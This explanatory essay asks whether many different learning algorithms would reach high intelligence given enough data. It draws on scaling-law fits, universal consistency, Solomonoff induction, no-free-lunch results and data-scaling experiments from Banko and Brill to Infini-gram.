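# Could many different algorithms reach high intelligence given enough data?

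## The claim and its three versions

Some machine-learning researchers hold that many quite different learning algorithms would reach high intelligence if they had enough data. Engineers now build AI systems by choosing a learning algorithm and running it on a large collection of text, images or recorded actions to produce a working program, rather than writing out the program's behaviour line by line. If the claim is right, the choice of algorithm mostly affects how quickly and cheaply a system becomes capable, and the capability itself comes from the data.

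A much-quoted statement of the idea comes from James Betker, then at OpenAI, in the blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). Betker had trained many generative models, which produce new images or text resembling their training data, and reported that nearly every model "converges to the same point" when trained on the same dataset for long enough and with enough weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). In image generation, large convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, produced the same images as transformers, which relate all parts of a picture to one another. Generating a picture piece by piece also gave the same images as diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans it up in steps. Betker concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that everything else is a means of using compute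 to approximate that dataset. The post contains no measurements of similarity, so its evidence is an experienced practitioner's observations rather than an experiment.

Betker later narrowed the claim. In answer to critics, he agreed that architecture matters when the difference is as large as that between a convolutional network and a transformer. He had meant two networks built from the same basic components, both large enough and trained for long enough on the same data. By "behaviour" he had meant a model's average response. He also described a bet on two pairs of models, all trained to the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The first pair is a transformer and a Mamba model, which keeps a running memory in place of the transformer's attention, both trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. The second pair is two transformers, one trained on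 the Pile and the other on Reddit comments. Betker would put "big money" on the first pair giving nearly identical average responses and the second pair differing.

One critic called this circular because it assumes that the Mamba model can be made as good as the transformer. The objection is partly right. The bet does test something, since two models with equal exam scores could still write differently. But it doesn't test how much data each model needs to reach that score, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether architecture matters. It is also unclear how different the models in the first pair are. In a later post, *Learned Structures* (2024), Betker jokingly gave Mamba as an example of reinventing a structure that already existed.

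Other critics defended architecture research outright. One granted that small tweaks to the transformer may matter less than data and compute, but pointed out that the transformer itself came out of years of architecture research. The same critic argued that a large multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of neural network, would lag behind a transformer on language however much data it had, because words cannot affect one another in a raw MLP. However, in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021) built a network from MLPs with added gating and no self-attention, and it matched transformers at predicting missing words during training. A language model evidently needs some way for words to interact, but it need not be attention.

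### The parts of a learner

A learner consists of an architecture (the fixed form of the model before training), a training objective (the score that training should improve) and a rule for updating the model. Next-word prediction is a convenient example because very different learners can do it. Suppose the text so far is "The box of old letters", and the next word is "was".

The simplest learner for this task is a table of word counts. Its architecture is a grid with a row for every pair of words and a column for every word that might follow them. The objective is to give high probability to the words that do follow, and the update rule adds one to a cell each time its combination appears in the training text. The row for "old letters" will give "were" a higher probability than "was", because the table doesn't record anything earlier in the sentence.

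A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a fixed-length list of numbers, which it revises as it reads. Some trace of "box" can remain until the verb arrives, though each new word overwrites part of the summary. The network's objective is the same as the table's. Its update rule is gradient descent. After each batch of predictions, the algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct words more probable.

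A transformer usually has the same objective and update rule as the recurrent network but a different architecture. For each position in the text, its attention layers compute how relevant every earlier word is and mix in information from the relevant ones. The word "box" therefore stays directly available at the verb, however many words separate them, as long as the passage fits in the model's context window.

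A learned program is the computation a trained model performs, as distinct from the learner that produced it. A recurrent network and a transformer might both learn a program that makes the verb agree with the head noun. The same transformer recipe will produce quite different programs from English novels and from chess records.

The three learners also differ in inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of the data over others that fit equally well. Every learner needs one. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two, and the three numbers fit both rules. The count table treats "old letters" and "old postcards" as unrelated rows, so it can't apply what it has stored about the first to the second. Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers and tend to give similar words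 similar lists, so they generalise from one phrase to the other. The whole claim depends on how far extra data can make up for a worse bias.

Training a large language model now usually has two phases. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next item in an enormous body of text. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) explains that nobody has to label the answers, because the sequence itself supplies the target. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the update rule makes the choices that led to reward more likely. Betker's post is about approximating a dataset, which describes pretraining well but reinforcement learning less well, because in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts produce much of the data, and two learners in the same environment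 will not gather the same experience.

### Loss and the scaling-law formula

Loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. For text, the usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a word is 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave it 1/100.

As models and datasets grow, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law. The form in widest use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

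L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, and it corresponds to the entropy of natural text, the part of language that nobody could predict. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data and training. The coefficients A and B set the level of those two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

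In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and the new values differ most in the data term.

| Symbol | Role | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | loss that no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | coefficient for model size | 406 | 482 |
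| α | exponent for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | coefficient for data | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | exponent for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the corrected values, the formula gives it a loss of about 1.97, made up of 1.82 for E and roughly 0.08 for each of the other two terms. Halving the data term would take about 6.7 times as much data, or more than 11 times as much with the original exponent. A modest change in β therefore makes a large difference to how much data is "enough".

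Extrapolation makes this worse. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for alternative curves that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fits did. Far beyond the range of the runs, the curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. This alone is reason to doubt any confident figure for the data that some learner would need to reach human level.

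The numbers in the table are for transformers. Another learner would have its own coefficients and exponents, and possibly its own floor. The loss of a count table with a two-word window levels off well above the entropy of text, no matter how much data it gets, because it cannot use the information in earlier words.

### Three versions of the claim

"Enough data" can mean an unlimited supply or the amount that people can actually collect or generate. "Reach high intelligence" can mean reaching a given level of intelligence or ending up with the same behaviour. The claim therefore has three versions, and people often use an argument for one to support another.

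The in-principle version is that many learners would reach high intelligence if data were unlimited. The in-practice version is that many would do so with data that can actually be collected or generated. A table that predicts the next word by counting which words followed each context illustrates the difference. If the length of the contexts grew without limit as the data grew, the table would eventually hold the right frequencies for every context. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 different ten-word contexts, and Chinchilla's training text had 1.4 × 10^12 tokens. Real writing uses only a tiny fraction of those contexts, yet a great many ten-word sequences in any new document would still be missing from the table. The pseudonymous writer Gwern says in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that count-based models at realistic scale memorise ever longer chunks of text but still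 fail to close brackets and quotation marks. Gwern also mentions AIXI, an idealised agent that solves AI in theory, as one of a family of methods that would need an impossible amount of computing.

The convergence version is that different learners trained on the same data end up behaving the same way. This is what Betker first asserted. It can be false even if the in-practice version is true, because two learners might both become highly capable but have different strengths. Something like this already happens in less capable models. The attention-free network of Liu and colleagues matched transformers in pretraining, but then did better on some language tasks and worse on others. Average loss can hide such differences because many skills barely affect it. Gwern estimates that always picking the right pronoun for a named person, rather than guessing between "he" and "she", improves a model's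 loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

Learners can also converge without becoming intelligent. Suppose a computer generates text in which each word depends only on the word before it. Given enough of this text, a count table, a recurrent network and a transformer would all learn almost the same probabilities, but they would have learned only which words tend to follow which. The convergence version makes a stronger claim about how similar the learners become, but how capable they become depends on what the data contain.

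Betker's other writing is closer to the in-principle version, but with compute instead of data. In *Compute Multipliers* (2023) he wrote that anyone can get a record score with any architecture, given enough compute, and that a new idea therefore deserves credit only if it beats the old one at a fixed compute budget. An improvement that raises efficiency by 20% at every model size is worth about as much as 20% more processors. This is a reason to care about architecture even if many architectures would eventually reach high intelligence.

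### How the claim differs from the scaling hypothesis

People often confuse the claim with the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern set out after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. The strong form is that once researchers have found a scalable architecture, such as self-attention or convolutions, they need only train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. The weak form, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, is that researchers must still find the right algorithms and reproduce the abilities of a mammalian brain module by module, because scale would improve each module but not supply missing ones.

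Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the labels "weak" and "strong" differently from Gwern. Their weak hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law in compute, and their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unpredictably as loss falls. Gwern's distinction is more useful here because it concerns how much remains to be invented.

The scaling hypothesis, even in Gwern's strong form, is about what happens when someone enlarges a workable learner, while the claim about many algorithms is about how many learners are workable. A person could consistently believe that transformers will scale to human-level intelligence and that nothing else would, or that dozens of learners would succeed with unlimited data but none will with the data and money available. Gwern leans towards both claims, writing that recurrent networks "probably would've worked" too and that the transformer's advantage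 seems to be mostly efficiency.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also comes close to holding both. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”* (2026), he restated a hypothesis from 2017 that clever techniques matter little and about seven things matter a lot. Four of them are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The other three are properties of the learner, namely an objective that can keep improving with scale and two items about keeping the numbers inside the network stable. The list therefore rules out many learners, although it names no particular architecture.

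A third, related view is that the quality and quantity of data do by far the most to determine a model's performance. *The Data Scaling Hypothesis* proposes its title as the name for this view. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* applies it to history, crediting each of the four big breakthroughs in language models to a new source of data. Even if that history is right, it doesn't show how many different algorithms would work. New data could have driven every advance among transformers even if a different algorithm would have learned little from the same data.

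## What learning theory guarantees with unlimited data

The best support for the in-principle version is a theorem in statistics. *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1977) showed that some very simple learners approach the best possible predictions as the number of independent examples grows without limit, whatever distribution the examples come from. Statisticians call this property universal consistency. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi write in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* that the result "stunned" specialists at the time.

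### Averaging over ever closer examples

Suppose a learner predicts the price of a house from a list of d numbers, such as floor area and distance from a station. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average price of all houses with exactly those numbers. *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions* (Györfi, 2018) splits any predictor's expected squared error into two parts. The first is the mean squared gap between its predictions and these averages. The second is the scatter of prices around the averages, which no predictor can remove and which plays the same role as E in the scaling-law formula. A learner is universally consistent if the first part shrinks to zero as the number of examples n grows, for every distribution in which prices have finite variance.

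The k-nearest-neighbour rule has this property. To estimate the price of a new house, it finds the k most similar houses in the data and averages their prices. This average can be wrong because the k prices vary partly by chance. A larger k reduces that error, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/k if the errors in the prices are independent. But a larger k also brings in houses less like the new one, which can make the average wrong in a different way. The rule is consistent if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, where n is the number of examples. Setting k = √n, for example, reduces both errors as the data grows. With 10,000 examples, the rule averages the nearest 100, or 1% of the data. With 100 million, it averages the nearest 10,000, or 0.01%.

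So far the argument assumes that similar houses have similar prices, but Stone's theorem doesn't require this to hold everywhere. Any target with a finite mean square is, on average, as close as one likes to a smooth function, so the proof can treat it as a smooth function plus a small remainder. The remainder could still cause large errors if a few unusual examples were neighbours of a large share of all inputs. Györfi rules this out by covering the space around an example with narrow cones. In each cone, at most k other points can have that example among their k nearest neighbours, so the total is at most k times the number of cones, which depends only on the dimension.

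Histogram and kernel rules are also universally consistent when the inputs have a finite number of dimensions. A histogram rule cuts the input space into cells and averages within each cell, and a kernel rule gives nearby examples more weight than distant ones. *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020) notes that nearest-neighbour rules need an extra condition in infinite-dimensional spaces.

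The ideal averages are the same for every learner, so all universally consistent learners end up making the same predictions, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. This means even the convergence version is true in this setting, which includes predicting the next word from a context of fixed length.

### Solomonoff induction

Stone's theorem assumes independent examples, but Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, does not. It predicts the next bit of a sequence by considering every computer program whose output begins with the bits so far. A program of length l bits gets weight 2^(−l), the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prediction is a weighted vote of these programs, in which shorter programs count for more.

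Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's bound on the total expected squared error:

Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] < K(μ) · ln 2 / 2

Here μ is the true process that generates the bits, and μₜ is its probability that bit t is a 1, given the earlier bits. ξₜ is Solomonoff induction's probability for the same event. E is the average over the sequences that μ might generate, and Σ sums over infinitely many steps. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The factor ln 2, about 0.69, converts bits to natural logarithms. The formula omits a constant that depends on the programming language.

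The proof starts with the shortest program for μ, which is included in the vote with weight 2^(−K(μ)). The vote therefore gives any sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, so the vote's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) · ln 2. At each step, the squared difference between the two predictions is at most half the expected excess in log loss, and summing this inequality over all steps gives the bound.

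If a 1,000-bit program describes the world, the total squared error over an infinite sequence is less than about 347. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to this total, so on average there are fewer than about 35,000 such predictions.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever without output and no general procedure can identify them all. No computable learner can have the same guarantee either. For any computable predictor, a programmer can write a second program that computes the predictor's forecast at each step and outputs whichever bit the forecast gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence follows a simple rule that the predictor never learns.

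In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that real systems may approximate. They prove that, up to a constant, another method can achieve a lower total log loss only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. They also collect preliminary evidence that neural networks favour short programs, including an experiment in which a network learned to approximate Solomonoff induction from the output of random programs. If many architectures approximate the same ideal, that would explain why many of them work. However, they leave open whether practical training favours short programs in general.

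The constant can be large. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the limit even with a terrible choice of universal machine (here, in effect, the programming language). But a language that needs an extra million bits to express μ adds about 350,000 to the bound on squared error, so reaching the same result can take far more data.

### No guaranteed speed

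Universal consistency describes what happens as the number of examples goes to infinity, but it doesn't limit how many examples an algorithm needs to get close to the lowest possible error rate. Luc Devroye proved in 1982 that no such limit can hold for every distribution. For any learning algorithm and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which a perfect classifier would make no mistakes but the algorithm would be wrong almost half the time.

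The proof uses a very large set of possible inputs, each labelled by a coin toss. Suppose there are 10 billion inputs and the learner sees 100 million random examples. About 99% of the inputs it later meets will be new, and it can only guess their labels, so its average error is at least 49.5%. This is an average over all possible labellings, so at least one labelling must produce an error at least that high.

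The result doesn't contradict Stone's theorem, because the bad distribution depends on the number of examples. With far more data, the same learner would get the same labelling right. Devroye and colleagues also prove a version in which the distribution stays fixed. For any sequence of error rates that starts at 1/16 or below and falls to zero, however slowly, every learner has a distribution on which its error never drops below that sequence. If the sequence falls like 1/log n, halving it requires roughly squaring the number of examples. The result holds even for infinitely differentiable targets, because such a target can still bend arbitrarily sharply. Devroye and colleagues add that no learner is best, since for every learner there is a universally consistent one that does better on some distribution at every sample size.

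### No free lunch and the structure of real data

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling inputs with 0 or 1, every learner correctly labels exactly half of the inputs that are not in its training data.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the reason with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose the learner knows that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these facts, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. The function f(x) = x gives 0. The function that takes the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 also fits the three facts but gives 9, so only an inductive bias can favour one function over the other.

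A learner cannot get that bias from earlier experience alone, because choosing a bias is also a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures that each use one fixed function to answer a question every day, and only those that answer correctly survive. If the population starts with all functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

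This is compatible with universal consistency. In the example, enough random draws would reveal all 19 answers, and a learner needs no bias to repeat them. The theorem matters as long as some inputs remain unseen, and in language most long passages are new.

The usual reply is that real problems are nothing like a random choice among all possible ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses compression to make this precise. At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, while real data can be shortened far more. Goldblum and colleagues used small trained networks to compress the labels of several tables of data and two standard sets of photographs. Even counting the size of the network, most of the labels took up much less space than random ones would, which rules out the uniform randomness that Wolpert's theorem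 assumes.

They also found that networks are biased toward simple patterns even on kinds of data they weren't designed for. They rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks learned to predict the labels, although they were designed for images and the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and its larger versions did so more strongly. Even language models with random weights showed some of this bias.

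A formula that Goldblum and colleagues use shows how simplicity reduces the need for data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

K is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained description of the learned program, and n is the number of examples. For a program of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the error on new data is at most about 6 percentage points above the training error, no matter how many parameters the network has. A program twice as long needs about twice as many examples for the same guarantee.

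The reply defeats the argument that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, each problem needs its own specialised learner. It is weaker support for the claim that many algorithms would work, because all the learners in these tests are neural networks. A different kind of learner would need to prefer the same sort of simplicity, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference counts as simplicity in some description language.

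It is also unclear why the data are simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that "the world is simple" doesn't explain much, and that people partly create the simple patterns by choosing what to measure and how to classify it. If so, a learner that does well on datasets people have prepared may do worse on raw experience.

*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) extends the no-free-lunch theorem to the more realistic case where some inputs are more common than others. It measures the spread of the inputs with Rényi entropy, whose exponential acts as an effective number of different inputs. Roughly on the order of that many examples is enough for learning, which can be far fewer than the number of possible inputs. A learner can still fail on an unstructured target, but only until the data cover the common inputs.

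### The cost of many dimensions

Theorists can guarantee a rate of improvement if they assume that the target is smooth. For a target with smoothness s and d input dimensions, the best squared error that any learner can guarantee falls, apart from constants, as

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Roughly, s is the number of well-behaved derivatives the target has. If s = 1, the only requirement is that the target never changes faster than some fixed rate. Setting the formula equal to 0.01 and solving for n then gives 10^(d+2) examples.

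| Input dimensions | Examples for squared error 0.01, s = 1 | Examples for squared error 0.01, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^3 | about 130 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10^3 |
| 20 | 10^22 | 10^4 |

The histogram rule makes the s = 1 column easy to understand. Each side of a cell must be about a tenth of the input range to keep the squared error due to differences within the cell near 0.01. That makes 10 cells in one dimension and 10^20 in 20 dimensions. Each cell needs about 100 examples to average out the noise, so the 20-dimensional case needs about 10^22 examples in total.

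Chinchilla's 1.4 × 10^12 training tokens would be about enough for ten dimensions. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions and would need 10^786 examples. Yet networks learn to classify such pictures from a few tens of thousands of examples, so they must exploit structure that the worst case lacks.

The last column shows how much an assumption can reduce the data required. In 20 dimensions, going from s = 1 to s = 10 reduces it by a factor of 10^18, but only for a learner that can exploit the extra smoothness. Györfi shows that the histogram, kernel and nearest-neighbour rules achieve the best possible rate when s = 1, but this doesn't imply that they would benefit from a higher s. In theory, a better inductive bias can change the exponent as well as the coefficient.

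### Representing a solution and finding it

Like the count table with a two-word window, a straight line fitted to a strongly curved relationship keeps a large error at every sample size, as Györfi notes. Large enough neural networks avoid this problem, because universal approximation theorems show that they can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is misleading to give this as the reason deep learning works, as people often do, since Gaussian kernels and even histograms have the same property. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and a learner also has to find them from a feasible amount of data.

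*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes two ways for a very wide network to train. In the "lazy" regime, the weights barely change, and the network behaves like a kernel method, whose measure of similarity between inputs is fixed in advance. In the "rich" regime, the network's internal features adapt to the task, which can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs if the original similarity measure suited the task badly.

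Mathematicians have proved that such gaps exist. Consider 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and a target of the form

a + ab + abc + abcd + abcde

where a to e are five of the inputs, and the learner doesn't know which. There are about 75 million possible choices for the last term, and all of them are uncorrelated with one another. A kernel method trained on n examples can only produce weighted sums of n functions, one per example, which it fixes before it sees any answers. These n functions can account for at most n of the 75 million possibilities in total. To capture half of the last term, averaged over the possibilities, any kernel method therefore needs at least 38 million examples. A network that learns features can take the target in stages. The term a is easy to detect, and once the network has found it, ab becomes easy to detect as well. Under simplified training procedures, theorists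 have proved that the number of examples this takes is roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

Parity functions are hard to learn by gradient descent. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of its input are 1. With 100 input bits, there are about 10^30 possible subsets. Yet a network with one modest hidden layer can represent any of these functions, and slightly more than 100 random examples are enough to identify the right one. Each example gives a linear equation for which bits are in the subset, and a computer can solve 100 such equations almost instantly.

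Gradient descent nevertheless fails. The gradient depends on the hidden subset only through the correlation between the parity function and the effect of a small weight change on the network's output. The squares of the correlations with all 10^30 parity functions add up to a fixed total, so a typical square is about 10^−30 of that total. The useful part of the gradient is then about 10^−15 of the whole, and random variation between examples hides it unless each step uses about 10^30 examples. Theorists have built special networks in which gradient descent avoids the problem by simulating a different algorithm, but that comes close to programming in the solution.

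Few natural tasks resemble a 100-bit parity, apart from codes designed to be hard to break. Parity also becomes easy to learn if the training examples show the running result after each bit, because the learner then only has to work out whether that bit changed it. So parity doesn't show that gradient descent will fail at intelligence. It does disprove the general claim that enough data makes the choice of algorithm unimportant, since one algorithm needs about 100 examples and another needs more than anyone could ever collect.

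Computation also limits what an algorithm can learn from unlimited data. The pseudonymous forum post *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A map already contains all the information needed, so more maps would not help, but trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the age of the universe.

Even when a network can represent a solution, running it may take too much computation. In principle, a recurrent network can carry out any algorithm, including the tree search that game-playing programs use to look ahead. But it might have to imitate a step-by-step computer using parallel matrix arithmetic, then run on that imitation a search that ordinary code could run directly. The engineers behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, wrote the search themselves instead of relying on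 a network to learn it. Any particular architecture probably needs an impractical amount of computation for some kinds of processing, though it is much less clear that intelligence requires any of them. Designers can also extend what an architecture can practically do. For example, Ebtekar and colleagues cite work showing that transformers come closer to general-purpose computers when they write out intermediate steps.

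### Acting in a changing world

Universal consistency assumes independent examples from a single distribution. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a critic who ignored that condition when applying Laplace's rule of succession to survival. The rule puts the chance of another success, after s successes in n trials, at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This would give a child of 10 an 11 in 12 chance of living another year, and a man of 80 an 81 in 82 chance. The rule is sound for tosses of a coin with unknown bias, but the years of a life are not independent trials with a constant risk.

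Statisticians can partly relax the assumption. *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* (2007) presents a consistent method for data whose examples depend on one another. The sequence must be stationary, meaning that its statistics don't drift over time, and ergodic, meaning that one long record eventually shows all of them. There must also be a limit on how fast the target changes. Markets and languages drift, so even a long record may not predict them well.

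If learning has to extend to new kinds of situation, there may be no guarantee. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) considers a learner that sees a growing part of an infinite set of inputs, each with one of two labels. On each input, at least two of any three possible targets agree, because there are only two labels, so some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the learner sees those inputs first, no number of examples from them will show which of the pair is correct. Any learner would therefore give the same answer whichever target is correct, and be wrong in one of the two cases.

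The problem is worse for an agent because its own actions affect which inputs it meets. The guarantee concerns average error under the training distribution. If one kind of situation makes up 0.1% of the training data, a learner could get it wrong every time and still have an overall error of only 0.1%. If its actions then lead it into such situations half the time, its error rises to 50%. More data of the same kind would eventually correct this, but if the situation never appears in the training data, the theorem guarantees nothing about the learner's behaviour there. The agent needs data about the consequences of its own choices, which it can't get from a fixed collection of examples, however large.

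Solomonoff's bound covers a changing world, as long as the changes follow a computable law. But the bound concerns probabilities, and an agent has to choose one action. Ebtekar and colleagues construct a sequence on which a learner that must name the next bit, rather than give probabilities, is wrong every time. On the same sequence, one of two constant guesses, always 0 or always 1, would be right at least half the time. They consider such a sequence unnatural, because constructing it requires the same impossible computation as Solomonoff induction.

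A more practical problem is when the mistakes happen. When a program of length p bits generates the sequence, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* bounds the total number of prediction errors at about 1.4p. For a 1,000-bit program, that is at most about 1,400 errors over an infinite sequence. The bound doesn't limit how early they happen or how much harm they do. A forecaster can make all of them and keep learning, but an agent that destroys its own hardware with an early mistake will get no more data.

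## Experiments that give different learners the same data

Theory predicts agreement between learners given unlimited data, and experiments can show how much of it appears with the data people actually have. A fair comparison gives every learner the same data, the same amount of computing and the same tuning (the search for good settings, such as the size of each weight change). Few experiments match all three, and those that come closest tend to compare learners that are already similar.

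### Choosing between confusable words

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) trained four learners to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". As with next-word prediction, nobody has to label the examples. The training text was a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem. Each learner trained on the first million words, then on the first five million, and so on up to the full billion. The test text was a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied none of the training text.

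Three of the learners use the words around the gap, and short patterns of words and parts of speech, as clues. Naive Bayes counts how often each clue accompanies each candidate and combines the counts as if the clues were independent. The perceptron gives each clue a weight and adds to or subtracts from the weights after a mistake, while winnow corrects its weights by multiplication. The fourth, a memory-based learner, uses only the word before the gap and the word after it. It picks the candidate that appeared most often between those two words in the training data, and if that pair never appeared around a candidate, it tries one neighbour at a time.

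Each tenfold increase in the amount of text raised accuracy, averaged over ten sets of words, by roughly the same number of percentage points. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words. Going from a million words to a billion cut the error rate from 3.8% to 1.2% on "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% on "among" and "between".

Banko and Brill, in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, describe a similar test of five learners, all with their default settings. The worst learner did better with about 20 million words than the best did with one million, so 20 times more text outweighed the choice of algorithm. But the algorithms still differed in performance with more data. The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so the ranking on a small dataset was a poor guide to the ranking on a large one. Another learner could not run on more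 than 100 million words.

Banko and Brill also measured complementarity, the share of one learner's mistakes that another learner gets right. For the two learners they compared, it fell from 26% at a million words to 24% at ten million, 18% at 100 million and 16% at a billion, so their mistakes overlapped more as the data grew. Voting, which combined the scores of three learners, beat the best single learner on very small datasets, added little beyond a million words, and slightly reduced accuracy on the largest datasets.

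This is some of the earliest evidence for the convergence version, but part of the convergence probably came from the clues that the learners shared. Banko and Brill sorted a sample of the mistakes that winnow still made after a billion words. In 57% of them, an informative word had never appeared in the training text, which more text could fix. In 42%, the clues were not enough to settle the choice, as in "It's like you're king of the hill". Any learner limited to the same clues would struggle with those sentences too. The experiment gave the five learners the same data, and nobody tuned them, but it did not equalize their computing, and the memory-based learner had fewer clues to work with.

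### Counting words at web scale

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued more broadly, from a decade of such results, that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat elaborate models with less. For example, the best translation systems of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases. Another program, which filled holes in photographs by copying from other photographs, gave poor results with thousands of pictures to copy from and good ones with millions. This suggested to them that many tasks have a threshold of sufficient data. They reasoned that people make only a finite number of distinctions, so a billion or so examples can nearly cover what matters in a task, even if the number of possible sentences is infinite.

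The argument compares a simple model on a large dataset with an elaborate model on a small one, so it doesn't show that the two would do equally well on the same data. Halevy and colleagues also thought that a trillion-word collection might contain everything needed to model some tasks fully, but that nobody yet knew how to extract such a model, so much would still depend on the algorithm. Their warning against abstract representations that have no counterpart in ordinary words has aged badly, because the neural networks that later outperformed phrase tables depend on such representations.

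The largest tables of that period came from Google's translation work. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored as many as 300 billion n-grams, which are sequences of n words. Even so, many good sequences had a count of zero, and the model needed some way to estimate how likely they were. Their method, "stupid backoff", scores a word w after a context c as follows:

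S(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c), if that sequence appeared in the data

S(w | c) = 0.4 × S(w | c′), if it did not

Here c′ is the context without its first word. The scores do not add up to one, so they are not probabilities. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the standard method, gives more refined estimates by accounting, for example, for the fact that "Francisco" is a common word but follows almost nothing except "San". Brants and colleagues found that stupid backoff approached the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the data grew. More data therefore made up for a cruder estimate, though both methods filled in the same kind of table, and neither could use anything beyond the last few words.

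*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on phrase length. The system sorts every position in a text collection by the words that come after it, so finding a phrase of any length is like looking up a word in a dictionary. To predict the next token, it finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the collection and counts which tokens followed it. The full index covers 5 trillion tokens, more than three times Chinchilla's training text. A single computer with 128 processor cores indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days.

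In a test on documents from many sources, using an index of 360 billion tokens, this method put more than half its probability on the correct next token 47% of the time. A five-word table built from the same data did so 29% of the time. The method's figure rose above 75% when the matching run was at least 15 tokens long, but the typical match was only six tokens. The method was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, and poor at recalling facts. It also gives zero probability to any continuation not found in its data, which makes its loss infinite, so Liu and colleagues measured loss only for mixtures of the method with a neural network.

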